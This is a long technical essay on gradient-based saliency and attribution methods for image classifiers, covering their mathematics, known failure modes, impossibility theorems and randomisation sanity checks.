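# Gradient-based explanations of image classifiers: why they are a weak basis for trust, and whether robust training can repair them

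## What a gradient-based explanation is and what it would take to trust one

A gradient-based explanation of an image classifier gives each pixel a score to show which parts of an image mattered for one prediction. The scores come from derivatives, which measure how much the classifier's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. People view the scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map or an attribution map. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017. They work on a trained network without altering it, and the fastest needs only one backward pass. Their inventors proposed them for debugging networks and for giving doctors a reason to accept or doubt a machine's diagnosis. The second use depends on the map reflecting what the classifier did, and a map can look sensible even when it doesn't.

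### From pixels to a class score

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) trained a convolutional network on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When a network of this kind classifies a photograph of a gazelle, its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Each of the lower layers slides learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative results to zero (ReLU, $\max(x,0)$). Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). The last layers combine the remaining values into one number per class.

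Those numbers are the logits. Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Training sets the filter weights by backpropagation. A loss function measures how far the probabilities are from the correct label. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to find the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight, and training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient-based explanation uses the same method with the weights fixed. The backward pass starts from the gazelle logit instead of the loss and continues past the first layer to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, $\partial S_c/\partial x$. Each of its 150,528 entries is the rate at which the gazelle logit changes as one colour value of one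 pixel increases.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradient maps to deep image classifiers and used logits throughout rather than probabilities. They explained this choice when describing a related technique, which generates an image typical of a class: a class's probability can be raised merely by lowering the scores of other classes. The same problem affects maps, because differentiating the softmax gives $P_c(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k)$. A pixel whose only effect is to lower the score for "impala" would therefore be highlighted in the map for "gazelle".

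### Where the gradient is a complete explanation

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, whose gradient is $w$ at every input. Anyone who has $w$ can work out how any change to the pixels, however large, affects the score. Together, $w$ and the constant $b$ fully describe the model.

"Importance" is ambiguous even for a linear model. Suppose the image has two pixels, with weights 3 and −1 and values 0 and 2. The gradient is (3, −1), which ranks the first pixel higher. The products $w_i x_i$, which add up to the score minus $b$, are 0 and −2, so the first pixel contributed nothing. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures sensitivity and the second measures shares of the score. The gradient would also be the same for any other image, since it depends only on the model's weights.

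A deep network is not linear, so the gradient gives only a first-order Taylor approximation. Near the photograph $x_0$, the score behaves roughly like $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $x_0$, but the gradient alone can't tell us how far from $x_0$ this holds. A feature can also matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero, if the score has already levelled off (saturation). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, illustrates a further problem, interactions between features, with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). The gradient there is (1, 1), and multiplying it by the input credits each feature with 1, for a total of 2, although the output is 1. Each feature contributes only in combination with the other, and one number per feature can't express that.

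*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is one unknown score for each input value but only one prediction for the scores to account for, so infinitely many maps fit. Every method has to add a constraint to select one, and the methods differ in which constraint they add.

### The methods

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues takes, at each pixel, the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels:

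$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score, but there is a decent reason to do it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, though the evidence for "ball" is equally good in both.

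Gradient times input, $A_i = x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, extends the product $w_i x_i$ from the linear model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it a reasonable starting point because practitioners already inspect such products when they debug linear models. It also tends to give crisper pictures, but Smilkov and colleagues observe that some of the crispness may come from the photograph itself. They also note that if black has the value 0, the method never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

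DeconvNet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus designed DeconvNet to project a single neuron's activity back into pixel space by running the network's operations in reverse. It undoes the pooling using the recorded positions of the maxima, applies ReLU to the signal, applies the flipped filters, and repeats. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that this procedure matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two ReLU rules into guided backpropagation. Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and $r$ the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. For three ReLUs with $z = (2, -1, 3)$ and $r = (-4, 5, 6)$, the rules give the following results.

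| Method | Passes $r$ on when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | $z > 0$ | (−4, 0, 6) |
| DeconvNet | $r > 0$ | (0, 5, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | $z > 0$ and $r > 0$ | (0, 0, 6) |

Guided backpropagation produces very sharp pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues state that neither variant computes a true gradient. The Taylor argument therefore doesn't support either one, because the values they produce are not the coefficients of any local approximation to the classifier. Wang and colleagues add that both rules discard negative signals, so they cannot identify pixels that count against the class.

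SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel as they moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends look identical. The derivatives changed sharply, although the prediction stayed correct throughout. An average over nearby images should therefore be more informative than the derivatives at one image, so they averaged the gradient maps of noisy copies. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values looked best, and using more than 50 copies changed little. They acknowledged that the speckle in a raw gradient map might accurately reflect a network that relies on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would remove real information.

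Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the gradient at the image with an average of gradients along a straight line. The line starts at a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, which stands for the absence of any evidence:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output being explained, and they used the softmax probability. The scores add up exactly to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice a computer sums the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, and the user can check the sum against the difference in outputs. On Sarpong and Commey's example, the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature one half, and the total is now right. The baseline (1, 0) gives the first feature nothing and the second everything. The model and the prediction are the same in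 both cases, so the difference comes from the user's choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with a uniqueness theorem. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and proposes four repaired versions.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reasoned that the last convolutional layer still records where things are in the image and already responds to object parts. Its output is a stack of small grids $A^k$, one per filter. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, the average gradient of the class logit over that grid's $Z$ cells, and then adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

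$$\alpha^c_k = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

For the VGG network, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph. The enlarged map is blurry, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied it by a guided-backpropagation map to recover fine detail (Guided Grad-CAM). They mainly wanted the map for "cat" to fall on the cat and the map for "dog" to fall on the dog when both are in the picture.

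### Adversarial examples and two kinds of robustness

An adversarial example is an image altered to change the classifier's prediction, but so slightly that a person barely notices. The attacker's main tool is again the input gradient. In the linear model, an attacker who can change each input value by at most $\epsilon$ raises the score most by shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. This adds $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ to the score, which can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny because the sum has 150,528 terms.

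The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and it needs a norm to go with it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm caps the change to any single value, while the $\ell_2$ norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. The usual defence is adversarial training, whose objective Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, write as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

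where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal L$ for the loss, $D$ for the training data and $\Delta$ for the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum looks for the perturbation that hurts most on a given image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to do well on that worst case. Finding the true maximum is too hard for a deep network, so training approximates it with a few gradient steps, pulling the perturbation back inside the budget after each one (projected gradient descent). With a budget of zero the whole thing reduces to ordinary training.

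A prediction is robust in this sense if no perturbation in $\Delta$ changes the predicted class. Nielsen and colleagues distinguish this from attributional robustness, or explanation stability, which requires the map to stay nearly the same when a small change to the image doesn't change the prediction.

Stable gradient maps and robust predictions are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient maps are perfectly stable, yet a small perturbation may flip its prediction. Conversely, a classifier's score can rise and fall repeatedly as the input changes without coming close to the boundary with another class, so the prediction stays the same while the gradient keeps changing direction. Any link between the two properties in real networks must therefore be shown empirically or derived from assumptions beyond the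 definitions.

### What trust would require

A map must at least depend on the classifier. An edge detector outlines the gazelle well without using the network, so its outline doesn't explain the network's prediction. The map should also depend on the class in question, at least where the evidence for two classes differs.

An explanation should also stay stable under changes that don't matter, such as invisible noise in the image or a rewrite of the network that computes exactly the same function with different internal parts. Sundararajan and colleagues made invariance under such rewrites one of their two basic axioms. Sarpong and Commey state the noise requirement as a bound, $\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\| \le L\|x_1-x_2\|$ for some finite $L$, where $\phi$ is the map, and note that raw gradients fail it in practice. But a blank map satisfies the bound with $L=0$, so stability alone is no reason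 to trust an explanation.

The last requirement, that the map should change when the classifier's reasons change, is in tension with the previous one. Nielsen and colleagues want maps that stay stable under small perturbations but change under an adversarial attack, which is itself a small perturbation. The two cases differ in whether the prediction changes. But a change in prediction is only a proxy for a change in reasons, since a network could reach the same prediction on two nearly identical images for different reasons, and a faithful map would then have to differ between them.

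Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier used, and plausibility is how sensible the map looks to a person. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map would highlight the snow and look like a failure of the method. A map that highlighted the animal's face would look convincing but hide the classifier's reliance on snow, which is the defect the user most needed to find.

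Much of the early case for these methods rested on plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye on 200 images because, they explained, there was no ground truth to measure against. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a localisation contest. Their error was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, whose training data had the objects' positions marked. That is impressive for a network trained only on class labels, but a good box shows that the map located the object, not that the classifier relied on it. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection themselves, noting that context can matter, as in a butterfly image where a leaf also received credit. They also objected to testing a map by deleting the highlighted pixels and watching the score fall, because the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data, and that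 alone could lower the score. They concluded that such tests generally can't separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving explanation, so they turned to axioms. Yet they supported their own medical example, a network that grades diabetic eye disease, by showing that the map fell on lesions a human could see. They expected retina specialists to use such maps to build trust in the network.

Making an attribution more faithful does not make it a causal effect. Sarpong and Commey stress that an attribution is a causal effect only under assumptions about how the data arose, which users rarely state. A gradient can describe exactly how a score responds to pixel values without showing what would happen if the patient's lesion were smaller.

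Nielsen and colleagues' tutorial covers how the gradient methods work, how stable their maps are, and how adversarial robustness relates to both. They noted that some maps hardly change when the target class changes or the upper layers are randomised, some change when a constant is added to the input, some are dominated by the input image, and some depend heavily on the baseline or the number of samples. They found no consensus on which method is best or how to measure quality, and warned that using the maps without understanding these limits could produce "a false sense of confidence". The tutorial is more reliable on these problems than on technical details. For instance, its summary table credits plain gradient maps with sensitivity, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues had shown they lack.

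Nielsen and colleagues based their main proposal on the observation that adversarially trained classifiers give cleaner-looking maps. They considered the robustness of explanations tightly coupled with the robustness of models, and called on researchers in the two fields to work together. They also urged work on models that are explainable by construction, which suggests they weren't relying on the first proposal alone. The evidence on whether the maps can be trusted, and whether robust training helps, comes from mathematical proofs, experiments that scramble networks or disturb their inputs, deliberate attacks on the maps, user studies, and comparisons of ordinary with adversarially trained classifiers.

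## What mathematical proofs say about the methods

Some limits of gradient-based maps follow from the formulas alone. The simplest case needs only one input and one ReLU.

### Saturation and the choice of baseline

Nielsen and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function

$$f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

Up to $x=1$ the output equals $x$, and from there on it stays at 1. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give the feature a score of 0, although it is the only input the function has. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 averages the slope on the way from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, which gives

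$$\mathrm{IG} = (2-0)\cdot\tfrac12 = 1 = f(2)-f(0)$$

The feature gets credit for the whole change in output. Yet in their summary table, Nielsen and colleagues mark Integrated Gradients as failing on saturation. They mark DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity on the image with its activity on a baseline, as passing. The entry for Integrated Gradients looks like a mistake, since they name a baseline as a possible remedy for saturation in their own text.

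The gradient's score of 0 is also correct here, because moving $x$ from 2 to 1.9 doesn't change the output. A score of 1 describes the whole move from 0 to 2. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that no method can both be complete relative to a baseline and give zero to every feature that has no effect close to the input. In this example, completeness requires a score of 1 at $x=2$, while the local condition requires 0.

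The score of 1 also depends on the baseline. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(2)-f(x')$, which is 1 for a baseline of 0, one half for a baseline of 0.5, 2 for a baseline of −1, and 0 for any baseline of 1 or more. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* uses a constant function to show that the baseline can't be dropped. If the output is always 5, no feature affects it and every score must be 0, but without a baseline the scores would have to add up to 5.

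For example, suppose a classifier detects two cues in a photograph of a gazelle, the horns and the dark stripe on the flank. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the respective cue is detected and 0 if not, and let the output be $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$, so that either cue is enough. When both are present, the gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives each cue one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the horns are present from the start, so the output stays at 1 and both cues get zero. A blurred copy of the photograph, one of the baselines in use, could have this effect if the horns are still detectable after blurring. With a black baseline, as with gradient times input, black pixels never get credit.

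Other users take random noise or the average training image as the baseline. Even "zero" is ambiguous, because black may be stored as 0 or as −1. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that this difference can change the map when the baseline stays at the number zero. Nielsen and colleagues saw no consensus on the best baseline, so they found it hard to recommend such methods as an accurate account of a prediction. Sarpong and Commey argue instead that every additive method compares the prediction with some reference, explicitly or implicitly, and that users should report which one. Reporting it makes a map reproducible, but the user still has to decide whether a black image, for example, was a suitable reference.

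### Logits can change while every probability stays the same

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, draw out what this means for maps. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, and the common factor $\exp g(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c+g)}{\sum_k\exp(S_k+g)}=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

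The probabilities stay the same on every possible image, and so does the training loss. But the gradient of each logit is now $\nabla S_c+\nabla g$, and since $g$ is unrestricted, the map can take almost any form.

If an image has two pixels and the logits are $S_{\text{gazelle}}=3x_1$ and $S_{\text{impala}}=x_1$, the probabilities depend only on the difference, $2x_1$, so the second pixel is irrelevant. The gradient of the gazelle logit is (3, 0), which correctly gives the second pixel no weight. Adding $g=-3x_1+10x_2$ to both logits changes them to $10x_2$ and $-2x_1+10x_2$. Their difference is still $2x_1$, but the gradient of the gazelle logit is now (0, 10), so the map highlights only the second pixel, which still has no effect on any prediction.

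The difference between the two gradients is (2, 0) before and after the change. The gradient of the probability depends on nothing else:

$$\nabla P_{\text{gazelle}} = P_{\text{gazelle}}\,(1-P_{\text{gazelle}})\,(\nabla S_{\text{gazelle}}-\nabla S_{\text{impala}})$$

Taking gradients of probabilities therefore removes this ambiguity. It also weakens Simonyan and colleagues' argument for using logits, which was that a class's probability can rise merely because the other scores fall. Raising the gazelle logit by 1 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the impala logit by 1, so the two changes can't be distinguished from the classifier's predictions.

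When the classifier is confident, the gradient of a probability is multiplied by a number close to zero. At $x_1=5$ the gazelle probability is about 0.99995, and the factor in front of the bracket is about 0.000045. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the gradient of the loss is also close to zero for confident predictions, so small irregularities left over from training can swamp it. They also show that an approximate version of the manipulation still works. If a fine ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, is added to the loss with $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=1000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 1. Two classifiers with practically the same probabilities can therefore have very different gradients, whichever output the user chooses.

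*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) deliberately built such a network by altering a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. Heatmaps computed from the logits at the last convolutional layer then tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two training runs could in principle produce such a pair of networks by accident, but its argument doesn't show how often that happens. In practice, logits often do well. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which compares methods on networks with a planted trigger, found that integration methods worked better with logits and Grad-CAM-type methods worked better with probabilities. For plain gradient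 methods, the better choice varied.

Logit gradients can look like anything, yet they usually look sensible. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that $\exp S_c(x)$ acts as a rough, unnormalised measure of how typical the image $x$ is of class $c$. On this account, the logit gradient points towards images more typical of the class, and the better this hidden model of the data is, the more sensible the gradient looks. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. An ordinary 18-layer network reached 78.0 percent accuracy. A version trained to improve the hidden data model had cleaner gradients and reached 72.2 percent, while a version trained to make it worse had noisier gradients and reached 74.9 percent.

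They then used the maps from each network to choose the least relevant pixels for the ordinary network, and replaced those pixels with the image's mean value. The ordinary network kept more of its accuracy when the maps came from the network with the better data model than when they came from its own gradients. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a logit gradient mainly reflects how its own network decides, but it fits their view that the gradient carries information about the data. One weakness of the test is that a map that merely locates the background would also do well. They advised practitioners to avoid logit gradients for interpretation, or otherwise to use them only with networks trained with a penalty of this kind or a penalty on gradient size.

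### Backward rules that redraw the image

Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet do not compute derivatives. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) compared both methods with the plain gradient, using a trained VGG-16 network and a picture of a tabby cat. When they switched to the logit of a randomly chosen class, the plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

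Their proof concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer, whose weights are all random Gaussian numbers with mean zero. This network has learned nothing, so a map of its reasons ought to be noise. Take a single patch $y$ of the image. Guided backpropagation returns to the patch a weighted sum of filters $w$. The forward half of the rule admits only filters that responded to the patch, which means $w^\top y>0$. The backward half admits only positive weights from the layer above. The result is a sum, with positive coefficients, of random filters that all point to the same side as $y$. Their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel out on average, and the component along $y$ remains:

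$$\mathbb E\big[w \mid w^\top y>0\big] = c\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. With enough filters the sum looks like the patch, and all the patches together look like the photograph. The choice of class affects only the weights from the final layer, and after the backward rule these are positive random numbers, so every class gets the same picture. Fewer filters are needed to average out the noise when the filters are small. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters brings the error below 0.1.

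The plain gradient also keeps negative weights, so the contributions cancel and leave noise, which is correct for a random network. DeconvNet omits the forward condition and also yields noise unless the network has max pooling. The largest value in a pooling window nearly always comes from a position where the filter responded positively, so the recorded positions approximately restore the forward condition. Nie and colleagues suggest that the imperfect match may explain the odd texture-like patterns in DeconvNet pictures.

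The result extends to deep networks with random weights. In trained networks, the filters no longer point in every direction, so patches in the directions they don't cover get no signal back and drop out of the map. That would explain why guided backpropagation removes some of the background, and it means the map depends on what the lower layers learned. For trained networks, "partial reconstruction" is therefore well supported as an approximation but not proved. Even so, it implies that the crisp detail in Guided Grad-CAM is poor evidence about the class.

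### Rules that lose the later layers

Another group of methods spreads the class score backwards through the network as "relevance". Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each neuron a share of the relevance of the neurons above it, in proportion to what it contributed to them. A popular version, the $z^+$ rule, counts positive contributions only. If $h_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its connection to neuron $j$ in the layer above, then the share of $j$'s relevance that goes to $i$ is

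$$Z_{ij}=\frac{\max(w_{ij}h_i,\,0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{kj}h_k,\,0)}$$

Each layer thus multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long chain of these multiplications produces the map. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that, as the chain grows, the product of the matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Multiplying any relevance vector by a rank-one matrix gives a multiple of that same column vector. Since software rescales maps for display, the user would then see the same map for every class, except that its sign could differ.

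A toy network shows how fast this goes. Let every layer use

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and start with relevance (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. One layer down, the two vectors are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Five layers down they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). Each multiplication mixes the columns with positive weights, so they can only move closer together. Negative entries can prevent this. The columns of $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ stay at right angles no matter how many copies one multiplies. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all use the network's signed weights, so the theorem doesn't touch them.

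A real network has a limited number of layers, and convolutions mix information more slowly than fully connected layers do. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the convergence by starting random relevance vectors at a chosen layer and checking how alike they had become at each layer below. On VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, every modified rule they tested converged except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. For one photograph explained with the $z^+$ rule, they report that the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by only 0.000371. They note that other researchers had used the same rule to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

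Some forms of LRP avoid this weakness. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the basic rule equals gradient times input and doesn't converge. Versions that subtract some negative relevance still converged at the usual settings. Stronger settings avoided the problem but produced noisy maps.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. For that case, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers one explanation for both failures by starting from the filtering of negative signals instead of from non-negative matrices. Under either approach, a rule that discards negative evidence to produce a cleaner picture tends to discard the later layers' influence too, which is consistent with experiments that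 randomise those layers.

### The impossibility theorems

Integrated Gradients avoids these failures, but a correctly computed map can still omit what the user wants to know. The classifier $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ needs only one of two cues, horns or a stripe, while the classifier $x_1x_2$ needs both. When both cues are present and the baseline is (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each cue one half for both classifiers. The map therefore doesn't show that hiding the horns would leave the first classifier's output at 1 but reduce the second's to 0.

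Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They assume that a method is complete and linear. Completeness means the same as for Integrated Gradients, except that when there are many baselines, the average output over them replaces the output at a single baseline. Linearity means that the map of a sum of models is the sum of their maps. If a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every feature then gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of switching a feature from its baseline value to its actual one over all the orders in which the features could be switched.

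The user's task is to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input. Perhaps raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or perhaps it would not. The user sees the map and applies some decision rule. Call the rule's success rate *sensitivity* when the hypothesis is true and *specificity* when it is false, each taken at the worst model in the class. Someone who ignores the map and answers "yes" with probability $q$ has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method does better:

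$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

The proof builds models that behave differently near the input but have the same map. We can see how with one feature, keeping the input at 2 and the baseline at 0 and comparing two more functions with the saturating one.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
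| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Raising $x$ a little from 2 leaves the output of the first function unchanged, raises that of the second and lowers that of the third. All three have a score of 1, because completeness depends only on the function's values at the two ends of the path. Any rule that infers from a score of 1 that the output would rise is therefore right about the second function and wrong about the other two. The argument extends to many features by linearity, since one can build such a function for each feature and add them up. It requires a model class that contains these piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do. It also requires enough room between the baseline and the region in question for the function to change slope.

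The same reasoning applies to whether the model ignores a feature for inputs close to the one being explained, which someone looking for a spurious cue, such as the snow behind the huskies, needs to know. It also applies to recourse, meaning which change to the input would change the decision.

#### How far the theorems reach

The result shows that conclusions about the model's behaviour don't follow from the attribution map, even when the method satisfies both requirements, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

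The theorem is also a worst-case result, proving that a rich class contains models for which the inference fails but not how common they are among networks trained on photographs. Someone who knew that a network's output only rises as a certain feature increases could rule out the third function in the table and draw a sound conclusion. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about single pixels in a deep image classifier, so a user who drew such a conclusion would be relying on an assumption that the map can't support.

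Among the gradient methods introduced so far, Integrated Gradients clearly meets both assumptions. The plain gradient is linear but not complete, and its values in the table differ between the three functions. Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that it can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. How small depends on how soon the function bends. At $x=2$ the saturating function has a gradient of 0, but lowering $x$ by 1.5 halves the output. SmoothGrad isn't complete either, and nor is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether either method works. It also doesn't count against using Integrated Gradients for its intended purpose, which is to divide up the difference between the output at the given input and the output at the baseline.

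Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state the task exactly and then query the model. Evaluating the three functions at 2.5 gives 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which answers the question directly. They report that repeated queries like this can outperform many more complex attribution methods. The advice is sound for a question about one feature, but for an image with 150,528 colour values, someone has to choose which values to change together and what to replace them with.

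#### Replies and extensions

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its impossibility result as more worrying than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it needs only simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while theirs needs functions with many linear pieces. The classifier $x_1x_2$ illustrates the problem if the scores are meant to predict how far the output falls when cues are removed. Removing the horns, the stripe, or both lowers the output by 1, so each cue's score would have to be 1, but the two scores would also have to add up to 1. Giving the pair a single score avoids this contradiction. The paper also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail, though the right groups still have to be found.

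*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) moves the argument from single models to families of models. When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining can produce equally good models that rely on different features (the Rashomon property). A ranking that is faithful to each model and never ties two features must then order these two differently for different models, so it can't also be stable across them. The core proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a version checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. As a remedy, the paper proposes averaging the scores over $M$ models. The variance then falls in proportion to $1/M$, but features in the same correlated group are tied. The result is relevant to saliency maps because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. However, it concerns a single ranking for many models, and a map that changes after retraining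 may still be correct for each network.

An explanation's stability under changes to the image can conflict with its usefulness, even for one fixed model. Suppose a classifier accepts an input $x$ if $x \geq 1$ or $x \leq -1$, and a user can change $x by at most 1$. At $x=0.1$, the user can reach acceptance only by increasing $x$, so a score meant to show which direction works must be positive. At $x=-0.1$, only a decrease works, so the score must be negative. If the score varies continuously with $x$, it must be zero somewhere between these two inputs, and there it indicates no direction even though a successful change exists.

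## Experiments that check whether a map depends on what the model learned

Nie, Sixt and their colleagues had reasons to expect that some maps would hardly change when a network's later layers change. Experiments can test this by altering what a real network has learned and checking whether the map changes. If a method gives almost the same map for a trained network and one with random weights, the map can't show what training added.

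### Replacing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this comparison into a widely used test. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They called this cascading randomisation. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see which layers a method depends on. They also ran the tests on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

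They compared maps with four measures of similarity. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which check whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order by score. One uses signed scores and the other uses absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches by brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. As a calibration, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

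The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. For example, a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones produced a guided backpropagation map virtually indistinguishable from the one produced by a copy with completely random weights.

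Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when computed on absolute values. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the persistent outline to the multiplication by the input. An image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, especially if most of it is black.

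Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the methods that pass, but on Inception v3 its SSIM values clustered at the top with those of the two methods that failed.

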